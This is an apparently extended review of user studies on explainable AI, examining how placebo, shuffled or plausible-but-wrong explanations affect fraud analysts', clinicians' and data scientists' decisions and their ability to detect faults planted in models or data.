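The analysts could escalate a payment whenever they felt unsure, but they escalated only 6 of the 500 with random features and 8 with irrelevant ones, compared with 11 when they had the score alone. In the study's 2022 preprint, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts could tell reasonable explanations from unreasonable ones but could not use this to make better decisions.

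The analysts were right not to change their decisions, because the score and the data were as good as before and it was best to ignore a worthless explanation. But the unchanged decisions don't show whether the analysts recognised the placebos or never paid attention to explanations at all.

The times are some evidence against the second possibility. Without the escalation penalty, the analysts took about 38 seconds per payment with the score alone, 49 with random features and 53 with irrelevant ones. They seem to have spent time on the placebos, perhaps trying to make sense of them.

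The irrelevant features may also have done some harm. The analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score alone (about 37 of 75) and 29.9% with irrelevant features (about 23 of 77). A simple test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.02, well under the 0.10 threshold that Amarasinghe and colleagues used, although they describe the placebo results as similar to the others. Accuracy hardly moved because the analysts also declined fewer legitimate payments. Dollar regret rose only from 8.9% to 9.7%. It would have reached about 11.5% if all payments had been worth the same, so the frauds they missed were probably small.

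This result is one comparison picked out of many, so it deserves caution. The analysts also caught fewer frauds with the real explanations, at 38% to 41%. They may have become more lenient as the study went on, or any list of features may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the data. Still, "no effect on decisions" is too strong a summary of this experiment.

Interviews afterwards showed that the three analysts had treated the explanations differently. One would look at them more closely only if they kept making sense in light of experience. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster without them. The third read and double-checked them carefully. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, at least some of the analysts checked the feature values in the explanations against the transaction.

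Such a check helps find data errors, but it cannot show whether an explanation is accurate. All of the irrelevant features were verifiable. An analyst who looked up the timestamp would have confirmed that the payment arrived at 42 seconds past the minute, but this would not have shown whether the model used the seconds.

### The fixed order and the three analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, too few to give each condition its own group, so they assigned payments to conditions at random. All three analysts went through the conditions in the same order. They started with the data, then saw the score, and then the explanations, beginning with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos.

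Decisions took longer with TreeSHAP than with random features (67.3 seconds against 56.3). Amarasinghe and colleagues think this may be because the analysts had by then had enough practice to learn to ignore unhelpful explanations. The escalation penalty included in these times is a simpler reason. Without it, the times are 48 and 49 seconds, so the analysts were no faster with random features. They escalated fewer payments, which may itself be an effect of practice.

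The order of the stages is less of a problem for the ratings. Confidence and satisfaction with the information had risen from stage to stage, so practice alone would have led to high ratings at the end, but they dropped. However, the analysts had already seen explanations from real methods for 1,500 payments, and the placebos must have looked odd by comparison. Someone whose software has only ever used one inaccurate method can't make that comparison.

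Five hundred payments per condition is enough to rule out a large loss of accuracy. The data are compatible with irrelevant features lowering accuracy by about five percentage points or raising it by up to three, compared with showing the score alone. But only three analysts reviewed the payments, so the results provide little evidence about other analysts. The researchers got the same results for decision time after adjusting for differences between the three, but a fourth analyst might have followed the red and green labels, or been so put off by them that they stopped trusting the score.

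### An empty explanation for psychiatrists

A much larger group of professionals did not rate a placebo explanation lower. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios, 12 of which came with a simulated AI recommendation. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a list of four relevant points from the patient's history, or rules of thumb from expert prescribers. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendations were "based on patients' ICD-9 codes", which are standard diagnosis codes.

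When the recommendation was correct, the clinicians rated its helpfulness at 3.53 out of 5 with the placebo, 3.54 with either of the informative explanations and 3.45 with no explanation. Their confidence in their own choice was 3.66 with the placebo and between 3.62 and 3.70 in the other conditions. None of these differences was significant, and the ratings for incorrect recommendations showed no effect of the explanation either.

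The difference may be due to the clinicians' placebo explanation, which was uninformative but plausible. A model for choosing antidepressants might well use ICD-9 diagnosis codes, and nothing in their training would give psychiatrists reason to doubt it. The fraud analysts, however, knew that the seconds of a timestamp have nothing to do with fraud. Another possible reason is that the clinicians were rating the recommendation, so they could have thought the sentence about the codes useless without lowering the score. This is less likely, because the fraud analysts were not rating the explanations directly either, and their ratings still dropped.

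### Shuffled reasons for insulin doses

A placebo explanation in medicine can also contradict what doctors know. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients in Shanghai. The system's own explanations list the ten items that matter most for a dose, such as an earlier blood glucose reading, and how far each one raises or lowers the dose. The researchers constrained these explanations to agree with medical knowledge.

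Eight clinicians took part, four with one to three years of experience and four with at least four years. In the main study they set doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. Their average distance from the doses chosen by three specialists fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, and their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then to 8.49. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 when the explanation was added was not statistically significant. Most of the overall improvement came from the junior clinicians.

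For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanation in the third round with a faulty one. They separated the features from their contributions and recombined them at random. In an invented example, the original explanation might be that high blood glucose raises the dose by 2 units and poor kidney function lowers it by 1. After shuffling, high glucose might lower the dose by 1 unit and poor kidney function raise it by 2, which is nonsensical and dangerous. Experts then checked that none of the items matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. The clinicians did not know that the explanations were faulty.

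He and colleagues report that the benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases became a loss, and that junior doctors were particularly susceptible. They conclude that poor explanations may do harm and disrupt clinical work. The finding is plausible, but it rests on at most 40 decisions, from four junior doctors and ten cases, and the researchers describe it in words and a chart, without a significance test.

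It is also unclear how the clinicians responded, because the benefit score combines accuracy and confidence. The score could fall because a doctor chose a worse dose or because the doctor prescribed the same dose with less confidence. Losing confidence would be sensible after reading an explanation that wrongly said high glucose calls for less insulin.

Even a worse dose could have had two causes. The faulty explanation appeared beside the system's recommended dose. A junior doctor might have missed the fault, believed the false reasons and adjusted the dose to suit them. Another might have noticed that the reasons were absurd, wrongly concluded that the system was broken, and rejected a good recommendation.

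Asking the clinicians at the end whether anything had seemed wrong would have distinguished the two, but He and colleagues do not report doing so. The study's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva includes the faulty explanations as one of the conditions and lists only decision accuracy and confidence as outcomes.

If the result holds up, the shuffled explanations probably did more harm than the fraud placebos because they were easier to act on. An instruction to lower the dose when glucose is high points a doctor towards a particular mistake, whereas an experienced analyst is unlikely to act on a red label on the seconds of a timestamp. The juniors in Shanghai had less experience to check the explanations against. They also gained the most from good explanations, which suggests that they relied on them more.

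### Laypeople and placebos

Experiments with laypeople show a similar split between empty explanations and absurd ones. Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people an app that appeared to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos, such as a request to enter age, weight and height because the algorithm takes them into account. Afterwards, two of the people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of those with placebos and all ten with real explanations. Eight of the ten with placebos also agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm easier to understand.

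The placebos may have changed behaviour too. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. But this placebo included a promise that the recommendation would give the best result, and all four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they had wanted the best result for the mother.

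Larger studies have also found that people's satisfaction with a placebo explanation does not reflect how much it helps them. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. Those given informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in a later test than those given placebos, but were no more satisfied. The placebo group did no better than people given no explanation. In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations again led to higher scores but no greater satisfaction than placebos. However, placebos were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation in that experiment, so they do not always increase satisfaction.

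Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo closer to the random features in the fraud study. They showed 796 online workers bar charts of the features behind two models' predictions of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. The group that saw bars of random length chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% and 54.2% for the groups that saw the true weights of two simple linear models, and 61.6% for the group that saw SHAP scores.

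Without the placebo group, 54.2% would have looked like a small benefit over guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with uninformative bars picked the model with the smaller displayed error. That rule is right for five of ten examples in one version of the task and six of ten in the other, and the placebo group scored 49.5% and 60.2%. People shown SHAP explanations scored 52.6% and 69.5%, so most of their advantage over the placebo group came from the second version.

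Laypeople judge a model more harshly when they can see that its explanations make no sense. In the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, students who saw boxes around meaningless parts of cat and dog photographs underestimated the classifier, even though they had been able to check its answers. The fraud analysts reacted similarly, but their low opinion did not affect their decisions. Both groups knew enough about the subject to see that the content of the explanations was wrong for it.

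### Wrong and implausible at once

The irrelevant features and the shuffled insulin items were both false and implausible, which made them the easiest kind of wrong explanation for a specialist to catch. A fraud analyst can see that the seconds of a timestamp are a poor reason to suspect a payment without knowing anything about the model. The random features were a slightly harder test because some may have been sensible signs of fraud, and the model may have happened to use a few of them.

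For the same reason, the low ratings do not show that the analysts recognised the explanations as false. Like the radiologist looking at an accurate map of the hospital tag, they would presumably have objected just as much if the model had really relied on the seconds. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several doctors similarly commented that the variables listed for the AI's advice did not seem physiologically plausible. Such variables could even reflect a real pattern that medicine has not yet described.

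A placebo explanation would be harder for the fraud analysts to detect if it listed a mismatch between the billing and shipping addresses when the score had actually come from the device type. The addresses would differ, and analysts treat such a mismatch as a warning, so an analyst could check every item in the explanation against the transaction and find nothing wrong.

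## Looking for faults planted in a model or its data

People often recommend using explanations to detect that a model misbehaves. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that a newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. Researchers can test this use by planting a known fault in a model or its training data. In most of these experiments, the explanation accurately describes a bad model, whereas the fraud analysts and the Shanghai clinicians were given a bad explanation of a working model.

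### Data scientists and the age of 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their daily work. The researchers then planted these problems in a well-known dataset from the 1994 US census, which people use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

Eleven other data scientists each received the dataset, a trained model, an explanation tool and a printed tutorial. Five of them used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which makes a prediction by adding up one curve for each feature:

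score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(occupation) + …

A plot of f₁ shows exactly the part of the model that depends on age, so if someone draws the wrong conclusion from a GAM plot, it isn't because the plot misrepresents the model.

Kaur and colleagues planted one fault by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as careless software might do to fill in missing values. Suppose, for example, that 250 of 10,000 people are 38, and that 80 of them are high earners. Changing the age of 250 other high earners to 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 32% to 66%. The model learns this pattern, and the plot correctly shows a spike at 38.

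| Problem | How it appeared | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age 38 filled in for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate groups | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
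| Old data | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

A data scientist could answer the last two from general experience, without the plots. The group noticed the four faults in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44, or a quarter. The scoring was also generous, because the researchers asked directly how each affected feature related to income and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more tests.

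Several participants saw the oddities and explained them away. One remarked that age 38 seemed to raise income the most and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" This participant then gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The two results agreed because both came from the same corrupted data. The test was a reasonable way to check SHAP for errors, but it couldn't reveal that the ages were false.

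On average, the participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Some trusted the tools because they were popular. One said they didn't fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed there was a reason for showing them. Two others mostly gave up on the tools, one after failing to work out how SHAP scores were calculated.

One participant wanted to ask the tool follow-up questions. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) had already built *Gamut*, an interactive display for GAMs, and Kaur and colleagues cite it as confirming that interaction matters for data scientists' understanding and satisfaction. It's less clear that interaction would make them more suspicious, because the participant who ran the extra test had explored the data more actively than most and ended up more confident in a false result.

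### Scrambled feature names

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same faulty data and models. For 97 of them, the researchers also made the explanations false by rearranging the feature names in the plots, so that the features that mattered least appeared to matter most.

The people who saw scrambled plots were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. (The reported test has 101 residual degrees of freedom, but 197 people should give about 193, so it may have left out some of the responses.) But they did not rate the explanations as significantly less reasonable than the other group did. They seem to have blamed the model for errors that the researchers had put into the explanation. The model did have faults, so their doubts were justified, but the scrambled names were not evidence of those faults.

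The doubts also had no measurable effect on whether people thought the model was ready for use. Across all the groups, 18.3% gave it a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds would have deployed it. Few people said they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool, and the scrambling did not change how many did.

One reason may be that hardly anyone understood the plots. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and only 1.9% could do so for either of the other two kinds of plot. About half were entirely wrong, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. People could not interpret the numbers in either the accurate or the scrambled plots, so they had to rely mostly on the feature names. One person who saw the scrambled version put together a story about a married, college-educated man or woman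 working full time and concluded that the prediction made sense.

Experience helped a little, in that people who had used machine learning for longer were less confident in the explanations and the models, but the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). One person with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with scrambled plots, while another with only two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later studied practitioners in terms of bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

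### Is the dog classifier ready to sell?

The census faults were in the data, and people had to find them in plots. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also damaged models directly and asked people to judge each model from its predictions and heat maps together.

The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and a heat map for each prediction. They then said whether the model was ready to sell to customers, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The heat maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, all of which had done comparatively well in weight-randomisation tests.

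There were five versions of the model:

- a normal network
- a network whose last layer the researchers had reset to random weights
- a network trained on randomly assigned breeds
- a normal network looking at breeds it had never seen
- a network trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles, blue sky for chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees

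Participants firmly rejected the second, third and fourth versions, nearly always because the predicted breeds were wrong. They could see this by comparing the predicted breed with the picture, without using the heat map.

The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training data, so the predictions of the network that relied on backgrounds should have looked fine. The heat maps were the main sign that something was wrong with the network. The table gives the average ratings that Adebayo and colleagues report.

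| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |
| Trained on random breeds | Not given | 1.31 | 1.94 |

With the first two methods, ratings fell by about one and a half points or more when the network relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the faulty network was rated slightly higher than the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on predictions and fail to identify defective models using attributions. This is true of the models with wrong labels, but seems too strong for the network that relied on backgrounds. Its average rating was 1.98 with one kind of map and 3.05 with another, so people must have been using the maps.

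Participants did not use the maps with much conviction. For all three methods, most said that the map had failed to highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some of them recommended the model anyway. Ratings also varied more than for the other faults.

Dogs are also an easy subject. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on predictions in a field where they can't check the answers themselves. A radiologist often can't check a prediction until other tests come back, so the heat map would matter more and the lack of conviction would be more worrying.

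Some faults leave no visible trace in an attribution. In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after mislabelling 10% of the training pictures. They compared its heat maps for the mislabelled pictures with those from a network trained on the right labels for the same pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. Even an expert could not have picked out the mislabelled pictures by looking at the maps.

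### A cue that nobody has named

The backgrounds filled a large part of every picture, so anyone who looked at a few maps had a chance of seeing the problem. A hospital tag is easier to miss. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a tag in the X-rays. They ask whether she could discover this from explanations of the network.

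The researchers planted three cues, one at a time, in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a slight blurring of the background. In the hand X-rays, where the network had to estimate the age group of the patient's bones, each cue appeared only on images of children before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, the researchers took images that it assigned to other age groups, added the cue, and counted how many it now assigned to pre-puberty:

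spurious score = share of images that switch to the linked class when the cue is added

A network counted as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

When the researchers knew about the tag, they could confirm it with a heat map. They picked an X-ray with the tag and asked for an explanation of the pre-puberty score, and the map highlighted the tag. Both choices mattered because an X-ray without the tag has no tag to highlight, and a map for a different age group explains a score that the tag was not meant to raise. Someone who has never thought of the tag will make the right choices only by luck. If 2% of a hospital's images carry a cue, a person who looks at heat maps for 20 random images has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing none that could reveal it.

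The difference between confirming and discovering a fault is even clearer with TCAV, a method that tests whether a network uses a concept the user has chosen. The user collects images that contain the concept, and TCAV finds how the network's internal activity differs between those images and others. It then measures how much the class score would change if the activity shifted in the direction of that difference. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were those a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints, the wrist and the ends of the forearm bones. When the researchers added the tag as a concept, TCAV detected the network's reliance on it. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, the results for that network did not differ significantly from those for a normal network, so a radiologist who chose the concepts from medical knowledge would have seen no sign of the fault.

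Automating the choice of concepts did not help much here. The researchers tried a method called ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. ACE isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

A network with a hidden cue might produce strange heat maps even for images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing maps from networks with and without the cue on hand X-rays that had no tag. The similarity was high for Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. The researchers conclude that the maps wouldn't alert a user to the cue. But they class 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the four methods did produce rather different maps. An engineer, however, has only one network. To tell that its maps are unusual, she would need a normal copy for comparison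 or some idea of how much two normal networks differ.

*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) is more hopeful, and suggests that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It compares explanations from networks with and without a cue, which is a good way to measure what information an explanation contains. This comparison doesn't show whether a person with a single network could extract that information.

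### False alarms

An explanation can also seem to confirm a fault that the model doesn't have. Adebayo and colleagues also gave tagged images to normal networks, which ignored the tag. The table compares the resulting maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. In each cell, the first number is for networks that relied on the tag and the second is for networks that did not.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
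|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second number should be close to zero, but it never falls below 0.41. For dogs, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

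Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map for networks that used the tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm figures. A likely reason is that a tag consists of sharp-edged letters, and the method draws sharp edges whether or not the later layers use them. This would make it look good at catching hospital tags, just as it makes its maps of a retina look sensible to an eye doctor.

The maps for blurred hand X-rays, by contrast, barely resembled the ideal one (similarity of 0.13 to 0.21), because a blurred background has no outline to mark. This happened even though the researchers knew exactly where the blur was.

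### Warning people about the cue

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the earlier study. They told one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

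| Shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning. Among those who were warned, only the people who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected it, probably because TCAV can score the tag separately. People who saw heat maps stayed at the neutral point even when they knew there might be a cue to look for.

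Calling the explanations ineffective is a little harsh, because among participants who were not warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV both lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. But 3 is a neutral rating, and a company willing to sell models rated neutral would still have sold the faulty one. The participants also varied in expertise. Only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning.

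### Clinicians and a pneumonia model that responded to age

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan published a larger experiment with a more realistic task in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

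The clinicians assessed two patients on their own and six with a model's advice. For three of the six, the advice came from a model the team had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that reported a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased model's heat maps accurately highlighted features of age such as low bone density, which lie outside the lungs and have no bearing on pneumonia.

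| Advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of those points. That gain was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps could have reversed more than half of the drop or none of it. They also raised accuracy by about 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they helped with bad advice in particular.

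The maps were accurate but looked wrong, the reverse of a plausible but false explanation. The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that a collarbone is irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia. In Han and colleagues' study, doctors who judged imaginary X-ray classifiers rated models much lower for maps like these. But those doctors had to judge the model, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to diagnose a patient.

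To benefit from the map, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, believe that it was accurate, and give the model's score less weight. The experiment recorded only diagnoses, so it can't show which step failed. A clinician might have dismissed the map as poor software and still relied on the score, as the radiologist with the hospital tag could have done. Jabbour says that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A map of the bones doesn't indicate age, so it takes some thought to work out that the model had learned to recognise old people.

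### How auditors caught the COVID-19 shortcuts

Some audits have succeeded. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied largely on things other than the disease. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021). Nobody had planted these faults, so the team had to establish that they were real.

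The team had good reason to suspect its networks before it drew any heat maps. Like several published systems, the networks were trained on positive and negative X-rays from separate sources. The 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections would therefore predict the diagnosis.

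The team first tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models also lost performance. The gap remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so infected patients whose lungs looked normal did not fully explain the loss.

The team then used heat maps to see what the networks might be using. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked side markers (the letters that label the patient's left or right), arrows, the edges of the image and the area around the shoulders. The team also trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the borders.

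DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test the features they suspected the networks were using. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

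The shoulders are the best evidence in these studies that heat maps can help people discover faults. Side markers were an obvious thing to check after the work of Zech and colleagues, but few people would have thought of the height of the collarbones. That idea came from the heat map, and the edited images confirmed it. Testing on Spanish X-rays alone could not have revealed the shortcut, because patient positioning differed in a similar way in both datasets. The same shortcut probably accounted for some of the performance the model kept on the Spanish X-rays.

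Without such tests, heat maps can't establish whether a network relies on the features they mark. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports Grad-CAM maps that mostly marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same network also marked monitor wires, tubes and annotations, "possibly" because the network relied on them. The caution is sensible because maps can mark a tag that a normal network ignores.

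Doctors can run experiments of this kind themselves if the software lets them. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for networks that read heart scans. A cardiologist who wants to know how a network detects high blood pressure can replace the muscle of the left ventricle with thinner muscle from another patient's scan and see whether the prediction changes. The cardiologist knows that thick muscle should count as evidence of high blood pressure, and can tell from the new prediction whether the network treats it that way.

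The two medical experts who tried the tool found it helpful, but they worried that some of the recombined hearts were not clinically plausible, because the parts of a heart depend on one another. In the example, the tool also lets users exchange only three parts, all inside the heart. A cardiologist could use it to confirm that the network responds to the muscle, but not to find out whether it also responds to a tag in the corner of the scan.

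## What plausible wrong explanations do to expert decisions

A doctor could have used general medical knowledge to reject the shuffled insulin explanations, but a wrong explanation that agrees with that knowledge is harder to dismiss. If the AI system's advice is also wrong, the likely result is overreliance, which means following wrong advice. A poor explanation can also cause underreliance, the rejection of good advice, by making that advice look bad.

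An experiment on how explanations affect decisions needs both right and wrong advice. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree will help them when the advice is right and hurt them when it is wrong, and an average over both can hide the harm. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) therefore separated and named four cases.

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
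|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing: the flaws may expose the error | Misleading: the error looks well founded |
| Right advice | Confusing: the flaws may put people off good advice | Convincing: everything points the same way |

### Chest X-rays with heat maps, text or both

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mostly through networks in the United Kingdom and Romania. All had learned to read chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each assessed 80 X-rays. An AI system suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays. Twenty suggestions came without an explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The same model made all the suggestions, but participants believed they were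 using four different systems.

Three experienced radiologists had decided beforehand which suggestions were right and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of it was clinically correct. If a suggestion was wrong, they instead scored how well the explanation picked out signs that would be relevant to that suggestion. Explanations in the upper half of the scores counted as good and those in the lower half as poor. These scores come close to measuring plausibility as a specialist would judge it. Nobody measured fidelity, so a "good" explanation could still be wrong about the network.

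Over all cases together, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. The separate cases look quite different.

| Case | Main result |
|---|---|
| Misleading (wrong advice, good explanation) | With text, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation |
| Revealing (wrong advice, poor explanation) | Poor heat maps helped participants reject the advice, while poor text helped less |
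| Confusing (right advice, poor explanation) | Accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heat maps, and 5.7 points higher than with both |
| Convincing (right advice, good explanation) | Participants were most likely to call the finding "definitely" present |

Kayser and colleagues report accuracy mainly for pairs of case types. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice (the revealing and convincing cases), participants given text explanations were right 76.5% of the time. The differences given in the paper imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with heat maps, and 84% with text and heat maps together. (Elsewhere the paper puts the gain from the combination over no explanation at 4.3 points, but these figures imply 6.3.) In the misleading and confusing cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and people would have done better with no explanation.

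### Why text did more harm than heat maps

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. One reason is that a language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the text to explain whatever diagnosis the network had already made. If the network had wrongly diagnosed pneumonia, the text still read like a radiologist's description of pneumonia, with a location and an appropriate degree of certainty.

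Heat maps revealed the error more often than text did. When participants rightly rejected the advice, they rated the heat map as more useful the lower the radiologists had scored it, but there was no such pattern for the text. A misplaced patch of colour is visible at once, whereas a reader who doubts a sentence about a faint shadow has to look for the shadow on the X-ray.

Participants also overrated the system that wrote text. On average, they ranked it first of the four and the heat-map system last. They estimated that the heat-map system was 17% less accurate, although both systems made the same suggestions with the same accuracy. They preferred the text even though the radiologists had generally scored the heat maps as more correct.

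Text explanations seem to have made people more likely to agree with the AI in general. They agreed 67.3% of the time when the advice came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped in the confusing case, where the advice was right but the text was poor, and did harm when the advice was wrong. The overall harm from text therefore depends on how often the system is wrong.

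Poor explanations did not seem to make participants suspicious enough to slow down. They took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with heat maps and 42.8 with text, but they spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones. Similarly, an eye-tracking study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that physicians did not pay more attention to heat maps when the AI's advice was unsafe.

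The benefit of showing text and a heat map together is the best supported of these results, because it remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, while some of the others did not. Kayser and colleagues think that participants combined the two sources. This is plausible, since the text often names a place in the lung and the heat map marks one, so a reader can check whether they agree. But both sources depend on the network, so they could also agree on the same mistake.

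### Bird experts and matching photographs

All of Kayser's participants had some medical training, and the paper doesn't compare the more and less experienced. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) compared experts and non-experts at bird identification. They recruited 136 people through birdwatching and conservation groups and an online platform, gave them an identification quiz, and divided them into 83 experts, who scored 84% on average, and 53 non-experts, who scored 39%.

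Each participant then identified 12 North American birds from photographs, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. The answer and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and each of the four combinations came up three times.

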